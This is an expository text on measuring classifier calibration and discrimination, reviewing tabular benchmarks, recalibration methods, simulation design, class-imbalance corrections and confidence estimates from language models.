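*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) tested 21 classifiers on TabArena's two-class tasks, with and without five recalibration methods. Venn–Abers calibration lowered log loss by an average of 14.2%, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. Beta calibration helped most often, in 67% of instances, while Platt scaling helped in only 50%. These averages are much more favourable than CalArena's results for tabular models would suggest. One likely reason is that the 21 classifiers included weak ones with very poor probabilities, such as naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, whereas CalArena took only highly rated models from TabArena.

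Recalibration seldom helped the strongest classifiers. TabICL (a foundation model), CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine all ranked higher on log loss without it. But Manokhin and Grønhaug fitted the recalibration on cases held out from the training data, so each recalibrated classifier was trained on fewer cases. They acknowledge that this makes the cause of any change uncertain. The AUC results suggest that the smaller training set mattered. Platt scaling and beta calibration normally preserve the order of the predictions and so shouldn't affect AUC, yet AUC fell more often than it rose with every method. CalArena avoids this problem by comparing predictions from the same fitted classifier before and after recalibration.

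In a follow-up, Manokhin (2026), in *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, sorted the 21 classifiers by their average rank on AUC and on the size of Spiegelhalter's statistic, and split each list at the median:

| | Better calibrated | Worse calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Higher AUC | TabICL, CatBoost, TabPFN, explainable boosting machine, gradient boosting, random forest | XGBoost, LightGBM, histogram gradient boosting, ModernNCA, TabM |
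| Lower AUC | Logistic regression, linear discriminant analysis, support vector machine, TabTransformer, constant base rate | Naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, multilayer perceptron, RealMLP, ExtraTrees |

Manokhin advises recalibrating the classifiers in the top right and leaving those in the top left alone, since recalibration can repair probabilities but can't add discrimination. The results for boosted trees support this. Venn–Abers calibration lowered XGBoost's log loss by 11% to 13% (the article's tables differ) and improved it in 85% of the test folds. It raised CatBoost's log loss by 2.1% and its Brier score by 2.2%, even though CatBoost's calibration statistic improved.

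The grouping is less dependable for individual data sets. XGBoost fell in its group on 70% of them, but ModernNCA and TabM fell in theirs on only 37% to 40%. Splitting at the median also labels about half the classifiers as worse calibrated, even if all of them are well calibrated. Manokhin describes Spiegelhalter's statistic as mainly a test of whether predictions are right on average, but it can also miss predictions that are wrong on average. The two articles also differ on the fifth recalibration method, which is Pearsonify in the first and temperature scaling in the second.

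### Disease onset in 11 databases

Benchmarks like TabArena test each classifier on data from the same source as its training data. In *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction*, John, Kim and colleagues (2024) also tested classifiers on data from other sources. They trained logistic regression, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network (ResNet and Transformer) on six health databases and tested them on 11, from North America, Europe and Asia. The models predicted dementia, lung cancer, and bipolar disorder in people with depression.

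On held-out patients from the same database, the four methods didn't differ significantly in AUC. On other databases, logistic regression and XGBoost had higher AUCs than the neural networks. John and colleagues measured calibration by the average absolute difference between predicted and observed risk. ResNet was the worst calibrated overall, but many models with poor discrimination had excellent calibration. The researchers therefore repeated the calibration comparison using only models with an AUC of at least 0.70 and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.25). They concluded that such models are equally well calibrated, but a non-significant test isn't enough evidence for that.

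Low event rates help explain why poor models had excellent calibration. Only about 0.1% of patients developed lung cancer. A model that gave everyone a risk of 0.2% would be wrong by a factor of two, but its average error would be only 0.001. Up to 4.8% of patients developed dementia, so absolute errors could be much larger. John and colleagues found that calibration on other databases was worst for dementia, which they attribute to age differences between the populations. The higher event rate may also be part of the reason.

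### How design choices change the winner

The data sets in a benchmark are rarely a random sample from any population. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) note in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* that researchers usually decide how many data sets to include based on availability or the computation required, and that many don't report how they searched for them. A confidence interval calculated over data sets therefore describes a hypothetical population of similar data sets, which may not resemble the problems a reader faces.

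Nießl and colleagues also measured how much freedom researchers have after collecting their results. They reanalysed a study of 13 methods for predicting survival from clinical and molecular data on 18 groups of cancer patients. They produced 288 defensible analyses by varying four choices: which data sets to include (nine options), which performance measure to use (a version of the Brier score or the c-index), how to fill in results where a method had failed (four options), and how to combine results across data sets (four options).

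Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four others came second at best. Even the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which uses no inputs and gives every patient the same prediction, came third in at least one. Ten methods came last or nearly last in some analysis. The choice of measure and data sets affected the rankings most. Changing one or two of the original study's choices was enough to bring most methods to the best rank or close to it.

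Even an honest researcher who adjusts one choice after seeing a disappointing result can unknowingly get much the same effect as trying all 288 analyses and reporting the most flattering one. The range of ranks probably overstates the problem for larger benchmarks, because some of these analyses used only eight data sets, and methods with similar performance change places easily. Researchers can limit the problem by fixing their choices in advance and showing how the ranking changes under reasonable alternatives.

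### Label errors

Label errors affect both discrimination and calibration. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, cases with a true probability of *p* are labeled as events at a rate of *p* + *e*(1 − 2*p*). With 3% errors, a perfectly calibrated prediction of 0.95 appears to come true only 92.3% of the time, so the classifier looks overconfident. Recalibrating it on data with the same errors would improve its test score but make its probabilities worse.

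Label errors lower AUC much more when events are rare. Suppose 1% of cases are events and 1% of the labels are wrong. Half of the cases labelled as events are then non-events, and a classifier that separated the true classes perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.75.

### Saturated data sets

Some benchmark data sets have the opposite problem and are too easy to show which classifiers are better. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) used a public data set of 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 250 of whom had chronic kidney disease. Eniolade fitted five classifiers and tuned the settings of four of them by AUC. On the 61 test patients, all five had an AUC of 1.00. A random forest and a support vector machine also classified every patient correctly, but logistic regression had an accuracy of only 0.77. It gave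 14 of the 23 healthy patients a probability of disease above 0.5, though still lower than the probability it gave to any patient with the disease. Its binned ECE was 0.345, which isotonic regression reduced to 0.022.

AUC gave almost no basis for choosing between settings during tuning, because the cross-validated AUC was 0.999 or higher for every model. Tuning may have selected a strong penalty for the logistic regression, which would pull the predictions towards the base rate of 0.625. Eniolade attributes the problem to a miscalibrated intercept and describes the predictions as too low at the bottom of the range and too high at the top. That description can't be right for these 61 patients. Their ranking is perfect, so everyone above a certain point has the disease, and the predictions there can only be too low.

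Intervals don't reveal saturation either. After recalibration, all 61 of the random forest's predictions were perfect, so its binned ECE was 0.000. The bootstrap interval ran from 0.000 to 0.000 because resampling perfect predictions never produces an error.

Eniolade then applied the models to 97 hospital patients from Boston, 23 of whom had the disease. The AUCs fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and the binned ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76. A model that gave every patient a probability of 1 would have a binned ECE of 0.76. Eniolade calls this a stress test rather than a proper validation, because the disease was much less common in Boston and 7 of the 24 inputs were missing for every patient.

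Even so, AUCs near 0.5 are surprising. Eniolade defined the disease in Boston using a formula based on blood creatinine, age and sex. Creatinine was also one of the models' inputs, so ranking the patients by creatinine alone should have worked very well. The failure therefore probably reflects a problem in matching the two sets of inputs as well as a difference between the patients.

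## Simulation: comparing predictions with known probabilities

Benchmark data sets record what happened in each case but not how probable it was. In a simulation, the researcher sets the probabilities and draws the outcomes from them, and so knows both. Yet Friedrich and Friede (2022), in *On the role of benchmarking data sets and simulations*, saw no difference between the two kinds of study in how they can measure a classifier. Their table of measures lists accuracy, calibration and discrimination for both. The argument runs as follows:

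1. Researchers calculate accuracy, calibration and discrimination by comparing predictions with labels.
2. Benchmark data contain the true labels.
3. Simulated data contain them too.
4. Any of these measures that works on one kind of data therefore works on the other.
5. So a simulation offers no extra measures for classification.

They contrast classification with tasks such as estimating the effect of a treatment. Only a simulation can show whether such an estimate is biased, because researchers don't know the true effect in real data.

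Accuracy and AUC need only predictions and labels. So do the binned ECE and the calibration slope, as analysts normally calculate them, but these are estimates. Calibration error itself is the distance between the predictions and the event rates, and a label doesn't show an event rate. By Friedrich and Friede's own standard, calibration error is like bias, because researchers can calculate it exactly only where they know the truth. The journal version, Friedrich and Friede (2024), rewords the entry in the table but keeps the argument. They are right that every measure for benchmark data also works on simulated data, but simulated data also let researchers calculate calibration error exactly.

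### What the true probabilities add

Suppose the ten cases came from a simulation with these true probabilities:

| Prediction | True probabilities | Average true probability | Share of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.85, 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.75 |

The outcomes gave a calibration error of 0.08. The true probabilities show that it is 0, so the whole 0.08 was noise.

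With known probabilities, a researcher can also measure how far each prediction is from the true probability for its own case, which is 0.05 on average here. The classifier is moderately calibrated but not strongly calibrated. An oracle, an imaginary classifier that predicts every true probability exactly, would have an expected Brier score of 0.1455 on these cases, compared with 0.15 for the actual classifier. The difference of 0.0045 is the grouping loss. On real data, Perez-Lebel and colleagues could estimate only a minimum for that loss. The oracle's AUC is the highest to expect from any classifier on these cases, so a researcher can use it to tell a poor classifier from a hard problem.

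Using known probabilities reduces noise even when the sample is large. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated classifier with 1,000 cases in ten bins, noise in the outcomes produced a binned ECE of about 0.04. If the true probabilities vary around the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1, using them instead of the outcomes lowers the ECE to 0.008.

In a simulation, the researcher can also draw hundreds of training sets from the same population, fit a model to each, and count how many of the models are well calibrated. A hospital has only one training set, so it can't tell whether that set happened to produce a better-calibrated model than most would.

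### Strengths, weaknesses and a plan

Friedrich and Friede list eight respects in which either simulations or benchmarks tend to do better. Simulations have a known truth and practically unlimited data. They start from an explicit model, and researchers can use them for more than comparing methods, such as choosing the sample size of a clinical trial. Benchmarks need less computation, are closer to reality and start from data. They also suit algorithms that have no underlying statistical model, for which a fair simulation is hard to define.

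Simulations do not always need more computation than benchmarks, since large benchmarks such as TabArena also need a lot. A more serious concern is that simulations may not resemble real data. A simulation covers only a tiny part of the infinitely many possible settings, and the researcher chooses which part. Benchmark data sets are often convenience samples, but the relationships in them were not invented.

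Friedrich and Friede recommend combining the two approaches. One way is a plasmode simulation, which keeps the inputs of real cases, including their correlations, and generates new outcomes from probabilities the researcher sets. The V-ECE benchmark similarly used real predictions and generated labels.

Statisticians rely on simulations much more than machine-learning researchers do. According to Pawel and Siepe (2025), 186 of 200 articles in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* contained one. To improve the design and reporting of such studies, Tim Morris, Ian White and Michael Crowther proposed a plan in 2019 called ADEMP, after its five parts:

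- Aims: what the study should find out.
- Data-generating mechanisms: how the computer produces each data set, and which settings vary.
- Estimands: the quantities of interest, such as the calibration slope in new patients.
- Methods: the procedures under comparison, including their settings.
- Performance measures: how to summarize the results over all repetitions, and with what error.

The last part includes the Monte Carlo standard error, which measures how much a result would change with different random numbers. If half of 150 simulated training sets produce a calibrated model, the standard error of that share is 4 percentage points. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues, 2023) turns the plan into a template that researchers can fill in and register before they start.

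### Foundation models against logistic regression

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) uses that template to compare three foundation models for tables, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with established methods. The study was registered on 8 October 2026. These models take the training cases as a prompt and predict new cases without fitting any parameters to them. They do well on small samples, so they might also need fewer patients to produce calibrated probabilities.

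The main competitor was Firth logistic regression with intercept correction (FLIC). Its penalty keeps the coefficients finite when there are few events, and the corrected intercept makes the average prediction equal the base rate in the training data.

Ebrahim simulated patients with eight characteristics. The 48 main scenarios combined base rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, training sets of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients, and four forms of the relationship between characteristics and risk. One form was linear in the log-odds. The others had curves, interactions or an asymmetric link between the weighted sum and the probability. FLIC assumed the correct form only in the linear scenarios. Ten more scenarios, for a total of 58, added complications such as 22 useless inputs. Ebrahim ran each foundation model on 150 or 200 training sets per scenario.

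Ebrahim calculated the calibration slope and intercept from the true probabilities instead of the outcomes, so the oracle has a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0. The main measure, called here the true calibration error, is the average distance between each prediction and a smooth curve fitted to the true probabilities. For the oracle, this error was between 0.0008 and 0.0041 rather than 0, because the smooth curve can't fit the true probabilities perfectly.

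The registered plan fixed a margin for each comparison with FLIC. A foundation model was "better" or "worse" if the whole 95% interval for the difference lay beyond the margin, and "equivalent" if the whole interval lay within it. For the slope, the margin was a factor of 1.1. For the true calibration error it was 0.01, or 0.003 at a base rate of 3%. The results for the 48 core scenarios were:

| | TabPFN-3.5 | TabICLv2 | Mitra-v2 |
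|---|---|---|---|
| Slope: equivalent | 37 | 36 | 36 |
| Slope: better | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Slope: worse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope: inconclusive | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| True calibration error: equivalent | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| True calibration error: better | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| True calibration error: worse | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| True calibration error: inconclusive | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every "better" result came from a scenario with 200 patients and a base rate of 3%, which gives about six events. FLIC was badly overconfident there, with a median slope of 0.53 in the linear scenario. With 200 patients and a base rate of 10%, its median slopes were only 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for TabICLv2. TabPFN-3.5 tended to be slightly underconfident.

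Because the margins are so wide, a result of "equivalent" in the table rules out large differences between the methods but not smaller ones that a user might care about. In 17 of the 48 scenarios, even the oracle was only equivalent to FLIC on the slope. At a base rate of 10% with 3,000 patients, TabICLv2 had a true calibration error of about 0.013 and FLIC's was between 0.006 and 0.009, but they still count as equivalent under the registered rule.

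### How often 3,000 patients were enough

Ebrahim also counted how often a training set led to a weakly calibrated model. This required a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, an intercept between −0.1 and 0.1, and an average prediction within 0.01 of the average true probability (0.003 at a base rate of 3%). With 3,000 patients, the shares were:

| Base rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
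| 3% | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

At base rates of 3% and 10%, no method reached a share of 80% at any sample size tested. Even logistic regression of the correct form fell short, so the shortfall is due more to the limited sample than to the choice of method. A training set of 3,000 patients with a base rate of 3% has about 90 events, so the log-odds of the observed base rate have a standard error of about 0.11 from chance alone. A model that matches the observed base rate will therefore miss the tolerance for the intercept in roughly a third of samples.

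The calibration errors were smaller than these failure rates suggest. At a base rate of 10%, about a quarter of FLIC's models failed the test, but the average true calibration error was less than one percentage point. Common rules for the minimum sample size are designed to give an expected slope of about 0.9, which is at the edge of Ebrahim's tolerance, so many samples of that size will fail. Even with all the tolerances doubled, none of the foundation models needed fewer patients than FLIC.

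TabICLv2 did poorly because its developers set it to divide its log-odds by a temperature of 0.9, which makes every prediction more extreme. If the log-odds were perfect before this step, the slope would be 0.9 afterwards, and a prediction of 3% would become 2.1%. More training data can't correct a fixed setting, and at base rates of 3% and 10%, the share of weakly calibrated models fell as size increased among the largest training sets. Changing the temperature to 1 raised the share at a base rate of 10% from between 8% and 13% to between 62% and 71%. A developer who looked only at AUC would have been unlikely to notice the problem.

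Ebrahim recalibrated the models by fitting a new intercept and slope to 500 further patients from the same population, after which all three foundation models performed as well as FLIC. This greatly helped models trained on very few patients. But it raised the true calibration error of FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 by 0.004 to 0.011 when they had been trained on 3,000 patients, because 500 patients are too few to improve on what the models had already learned from 3,000. Recalibrating with 100 patients usually made calibration worse, and isotonic regression was the worst method with either 100 or 500.

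Cox's test of calibration had almost no power in Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations, which applied it to the training data. On new data in this study, however, it was among the best of the tests that need only predictions and outcomes. It detected a true calibration error of 0.01 about 40% of the time and one of 0.05 about 98% of the time. Spiegelhalter's test was among the weakest. The EDGE test did about as well as Cox's, but Ebrahim helped to develop it.

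### The random designs

A grid of scenarios may favour one method by chance. Ebrahim therefore drew another 1,000 designs at random, with base rates from 2% to 40%, 150 to 4,000 training patients, 4 to 30 inputs and an oracle AUC from 0.65 to 0.90. He fitted a regression model relating each foundation model's advantage over FLIC to these settings. If the grid was representative, this regression should have predicted the results of the 48 core scenarios.

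It did so in only 12 scenarios for TabPFN-3.5, 12 for TabICLv2 and 15 for Mitra-v2, but the registered plan required 40. With 200 patients, it predicted a larger advantage for the foundation models than the grid had shown, and no scenario agreed. With 3,000 patients, it predicted small losses that the grid had not shown. This may be partly because the regression ignored how the effect of sample size depends on the number of inputs. When Ebrahim later added that interaction, agreement rose to between 26 and 29 scenarios, still too few even for the plan's lower standard of partial agreement.

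According to the plan, the random designs then count as the general result, and they are more favorable to the foundation models. A foundation model's true calibration error was more than 0.01 lower than FLIC's in 25% to 38% of the designs and more than 0.01 higher in none. Its slope was better by more than the margin in 55% to 63% of designs and worse in about 4%. Most of the large reductions in calibration error were in small samples with many inputs.

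The article's title therefore describes the fixed scenarios better than the random ones. In some of the random designs, though, no careful statistician would use FLIC as the study did. A base rate of 2% and 150 patients give three events, from which FLIC might have to estimate 30 or more coefficients. Doing better than FLIC on such data is not much of an achievement, although a user with such data might still find the better probabilities useful.

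### Four clinical data sets

Ebrahim also tested the models on four sets of real patient data, from a stroke trial, a trial of people with severe bleeding after an injury, hospital records of sepsis, and intensive care. These analyses departed from the plan in several ways. For example, the injury trial's data had no dates, so Ebrahim held out whole hospitals instead of later patients, and he skipped three planned checks for lack of computing time. Ebrahim therefore labels the results exploratory.

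When the training and test populations had similar base rates, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were again better calibrated than FLIC if there were few training patients. For predictions of death within 14 days of a stroke, TabPFN-3.5's calibration error was 0.024 lower than FLIC's with 200 training patients, but only 0.0005 lower with 3,000.

A change in the base rate affected calibration far more than the choice of model did. After six months, 80% of the British stroke patients used for training were dead or dependent, compared with 55% of those in the other countries. For sepsis, the death rate was 4.9% in the training data and 19% in the test data. All the models had large errors in the calibration intercept, from −1.1 to −1.5 for stroke and from 1.2 to 1.5 for sepsis. The base rates differ by 1.2 in log-odds for stroke and 1.5 for sepsis, so the shift in the base rate alone accounts for most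 of the error. Recalibrating on 500 local patients reduced the calibration error from over 0.20 to about 0.02 for stroke and from about 0.13 to 0.03 for sepsis.

Ebrahim linked the two halves of the study with a plasmode simulation, which kept the real patients' characteristics, set the true probabilities with a formula that included a curve and an interaction, and drew new outcomes. TabPFN-3.5's median slopes lay between 0.97 and 1.08 and Mitra-v2's between 0.92 and 1.03, close to those in the grid. FLIC did worse than in the grid. Its median slope with 3,000 of the injured patients was 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 for simulated patients. This result and those from the random designs suggest that the fixed scenarios were too easy for FLIC.

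### Training on balanced classes

Simulations have given clearer results about balancing the classes before training, which many machine learning researchers do when events are rare. Researchers discard non-events at random (undersampling), repeat events (oversampling), or create artificial events by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE).

The effect on the probabilities follows from arithmetic. If 10% of cases are events, undersampling keeps all the events and one non-event in nine. The odds of an event become nine times as high for every kind of case, so a true probability of *p* becomes

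9*p* / (1 + 8*p*).

| True probability | After balancing |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 |

A model that learns the balanced data perfectly will give a probability of 0.5 to a patient whose true probability is 0.1. The order of the patients doesn't change, so neither does the AUC. The calibration slope is still 1, and the calibration intercept is −log 9, or −2.20.

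Real training sets are finite, and balancing might still help a model to rank cases. van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this for ordinary and penalized logistic regression. Following the ADEMP plan, they set up 24 scenarios with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases and 3 to 24 inputs, drew 2,000 training sets for each scenario, and tested the models on 100,000 new cases. The calibration intercepts were close to what the arithmetic predicts:

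| Base rate | Intercept predicted by the arithmetic | Median intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Even those small deviations may be noise, because the intercepts were estimated from outcomes in a single test set for each scenario, and a test set with 1,000 events gives a standard error of about 0.03.

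Balancing did not improve discrimination. It never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often reduced the AUC because it discards so much data. At a base rate of 1%, undersampling shrank a training set of 2,500 to about 25 events and 25 non-events, and ordinary logistic regression with 24 inputs then failed to converge. Oversampling and SMOTE also made the predictions too extreme, with calibration slopes below 1.

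People usually balance the data because a classifier trained on rare events almost never predicts yes. With a base rate of 1% and a threshold of 0.5, the unbalanced models in the simulation had a median sensitivity of 0%. But 0.5 is too high a threshold for a rare event. Lowering it to the base rate gave about the same sensitivity and specificity as balancing, without changing the predicted probabilities.

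Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also fitted models to data from 3,369 premenopausal women with tumours in or near the ovaries, 20% of which were malignant. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing, but balancing changed the calibration intercept from about 0.05 to between −1.3 and −1.5. They found that at thresholds of 0.3 or higher, using the balanced models did more harm than treating nobody. By the arithmetic above, a prediction of 0.3 from a balanced model corresponds to a true probability of about 0.09 in these women.

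More flexible methods than logistic regression might respond differently to balancing. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, combined six algorithms with four balancing methods and a control, making 30 models for each data set. They tested these in 18 scenarios with base rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. At 20%, logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and XGBoost were all well calibrated without balancing. With balancing, these models overestimated risk, except for random forests after oversampling. RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble, which have built-in balancing, had median intercepts of about −1.3 even without further balancing, close to the −1.39 expected from the arithmetic.

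The effect on AUC was less uniform. At a base rate of 2%, every balancing method raised the AUC of support vector machines and random forests but lowered that of XGBoost. Someone who prefers a support vector machine may therefore have a reason to balance the classes and then recalibrate. Carriero and colleagues found that correcting the intercept removed most of the differences in Brier score but left the slopes unchanged. They fitted the correction to the test data, which automatically makes the intercept 0, so the correction would be less exact in practice.

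For plain undersampling or oversampling, an analyst can also correct the predicted probabilities afterwards, since the change in the base rate is known. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance* proposes a plug-in correction for models trained on balanced data, and reports that they are very poorly calibrated without it, both in simulations and in data from the same stroke trial that Ebrahim used. For logistic regression, leaving the data unbalanced is simpler and works just as well.

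### How chosen scenarios can mislead

Reporting only the AUC of support vector machines at a base rate of 2% would make balancing look good in the results of Carriero and colleagues. Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, showed how misleading such choices can be, using a method they invented for the purpose, AINET. It fits a random forest to identify which inputs seem important, then uses the result to set the penalties in an elastic net, a standard form of penalized regression. They expected no advantage from AINET in the data they planned to simulate, although the approach sounds sensible.

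They registered a plan with 128 scenarios and the Brier score as a measure. As expected, AINET did almost exactly as well as the ordinary elastic net, and no better than plain logistic regression. Then they set about making it look better, in three steps:

1. They changed the simulated data. With a curved effect, few relevant inputs and few events for each input, AINET beat logistic regression.
2. They removed the ordinary elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still hardly improved on it.
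3. They reported only the scenarios with few events for each input, since AINET didn't win in all the others.

Researchers could justify every step in an article by saying that curved effects are realistic, the remaining competitors cover a range of flexibility, and journal editors want short papers. A reader who read only the final results would see the new method beat established ones in difficult conditions. Each number would be correct, and a reviewer could at most ask about the missing competitor.

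Researchers who use benchmark data can do similar things, as Nießl and colleagues showed with their 288 analyses of one study. But they have a limited number of data sets, whereas researchers who run simulations can easily generate new ones until they get a favourable result. They can also change the random seed. If two methods are equally good and a researcher tries 20 different seeds, there is a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant advantage for the preferred method. Pawel and colleagues also warn against switching measures, for example from the Brier score to AUC when the new method ranks cases well but gives poor probabilities.

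Researchers can also select data sets openly and for a useful purpose. Orzechowski and Moore (2021), in *Generative and reproducible benchmarks for comprehensive evaluation of machine learning classifiers*, searched for 40 formulas on which common algorithms differ as much as possible. In each search, they altered the outcomes until one algorithm did well and another badly. The resulting data sets can show a developer where an algorithm fails, but the number of wins on them would be a poor guide to how often it wins elsewhere. They are also of limited use for studying probabilities, because the outcome is 1 for the half of the cases with the highest values of the formula and 0 for the rest, so every true probability is 0 or 1.

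Pawel and colleagues recommend registering a plan, sharing the code, and looking for conditions in which a new method breaks down. They also suggest hiding the methods' names from whoever analyses the results. They admit that registration is easier to evade in simulations than in experiments on people, because a researcher can run the whole study before registering the plan. Registration also can't make a poor choice of scenarios representative. Ebrahim fixed the 48 core scenarios in advance, but the random designs still gave a different answer. Drawing the settings at random reduces dependence on a few chosen scenarios, although someone still has to choose the ranges.

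## Confidence in neural networks and language models

ADNEX predicts whether a tumour is malignant, which is the same event whichever model predicts it. A language model answering questions has no such fixed event, so researchers usually define the event as "the model's own answer is correct" and treat the model's confidence in its answer as the prediction. They do the same for image classifiers with hundreds of classes.

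When confidence is the predicted probability that a model's answer is correct, the base rate is the model's accuracy, so two models can have different base rates on the same questions. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 90%. Like any constant prediction of the base rate, these confidences have a calibration error of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. Someone could use them to estimate that about 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, but not to decide which ones to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUC alongside calibration error for this reason.

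*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does not highlight the lowest calibration error in some of its tables, because recalibration methods that flatten the scores reach values near zero.

### Why AUCs are hard to compare across models

When two classifiers predict malignancy in the same patients, their AUCs use the same events and non-events. With correctness as the event, each model has its own. Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions and give each question exactly the same confidence, but differ in which answers are right:

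| | Confidence | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy questions | 0.95 | right | right | right |
| 10 hard questions | 0.60 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 10 misleading questions | 0.95 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Calibration error | | 0.115 | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| AUC | | 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

B and C each correct ten of A's errors. B's AUC is much lower than A's because B answers the low-confidence questions correctly, and C's AUC is perfect because its remaining errors all have low confidence.

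Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, found a similar effect in real models. He asked 33 language models up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUC rose from 0.565 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.798 for Opus 4.5. To find out why, Cacioli looked at the questions that each older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 answered 83% of them correctly but was almost as confident as Gemma 3 in the answers that were still wrong. Opus 4.5 corrected only 35%, but its confidence in the remaining errors was 8 points lower than Opus 4.1's, so only the Opus models had become better at recognizing their errors.

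Accurate models also make too few errors for a precise estimate of AUC. When Cacioli divided the questions into six subject groups, the typical model made 20 errors in a group, and the typical 95% interval for the AUC was 0.20 wide. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered all 108 questions correctly, so its AUC is undefined. Its calibration error can still be calculated. Accuracy was 1 at every level of confidence and the average confidence was 0.786, so the error was 0.214, all of it underconfidence.

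The AUC also depends on which answers are paired. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) examines several attempts at each question. For one measure of certainty, the AUC was 0.80 over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, but 99% of these pairs came from different questions. When both answers were to the same question, the AUC was only 0.58. The measure could help identify which questions were hard for a model, but was poor at identifying which of the model's attempts at a question was right.

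### Where the confidence comes from

A neural network that classifies images calculates a score *z* for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The highest of these is the confidence, and comparing it with how often the chosen class is right tests top-class calibration.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. For longer answers, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) uses the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and their geometric mean, which corresponds to the average log-probability, is 0.71. Neither number is the probability that the answer is correct,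 because a model can express one fact in many ways, which divides the probability among the wordings. Such scores can rank answers, but they need recalibration before anyone reads them as probabilities of being correct.

A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which also works when a company does not reveal token probabilities. These percentages often vary little, though. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions mostly gave a few high values, which did not correlate with accuracy on scientific questions.

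Researchers can also ask a model the same question ten times and use the share of answers that agree as the confidence. Semantic entropy is a variant that groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. Both methods need several answers to each question, and they fail when a model makes the same mistake every time.

Errors in recording a model's confidence can be mistaken for a property of the model. In the first version of Cacioli's study, GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had an AUC of 0.53. His software had filled in a confidence of 50 for 980 of its 1,500 answers because it couldn't find a number in the output. Without these values, the AUC was 0.80.

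### Grading free-text answers

Software can check a multiple-choice answer against a key, but grading a free-text answer takes judgment. Researchers usually give this task to another language model, along with a reference answer. In *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the grader sorts answers into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. If the reference answer is 24.8, then "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. AUC and calibration error require each answer to be marked either correct or incorrect, so the analyst must also decide how to count partially correct answers.

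Grading mistakes are label errors, and they matter most for accurate models because they can outnumber the real errors. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 172 Spanish medical examination questions. Only one of its answers was marked wrong, on a question about preventing hip fractures. The official answer to that question is more than a decade old and may no longer reflect current practice.

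Mathematical proofs allow stricter grading because a computer can check every step, but it can't tell whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, excluded two proofs that were correct only because the problem as written lacked a condition.

### Overconfident networks

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities in two-class problems. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that this was no longer true of the larger networks then in use. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 5-layer network had a binned ECE of 0.049. A 110-layer network was more accurate but had a binned ECE of 0.165, mostly from overconfidence. Temperature scaling reduced this to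 0.013.

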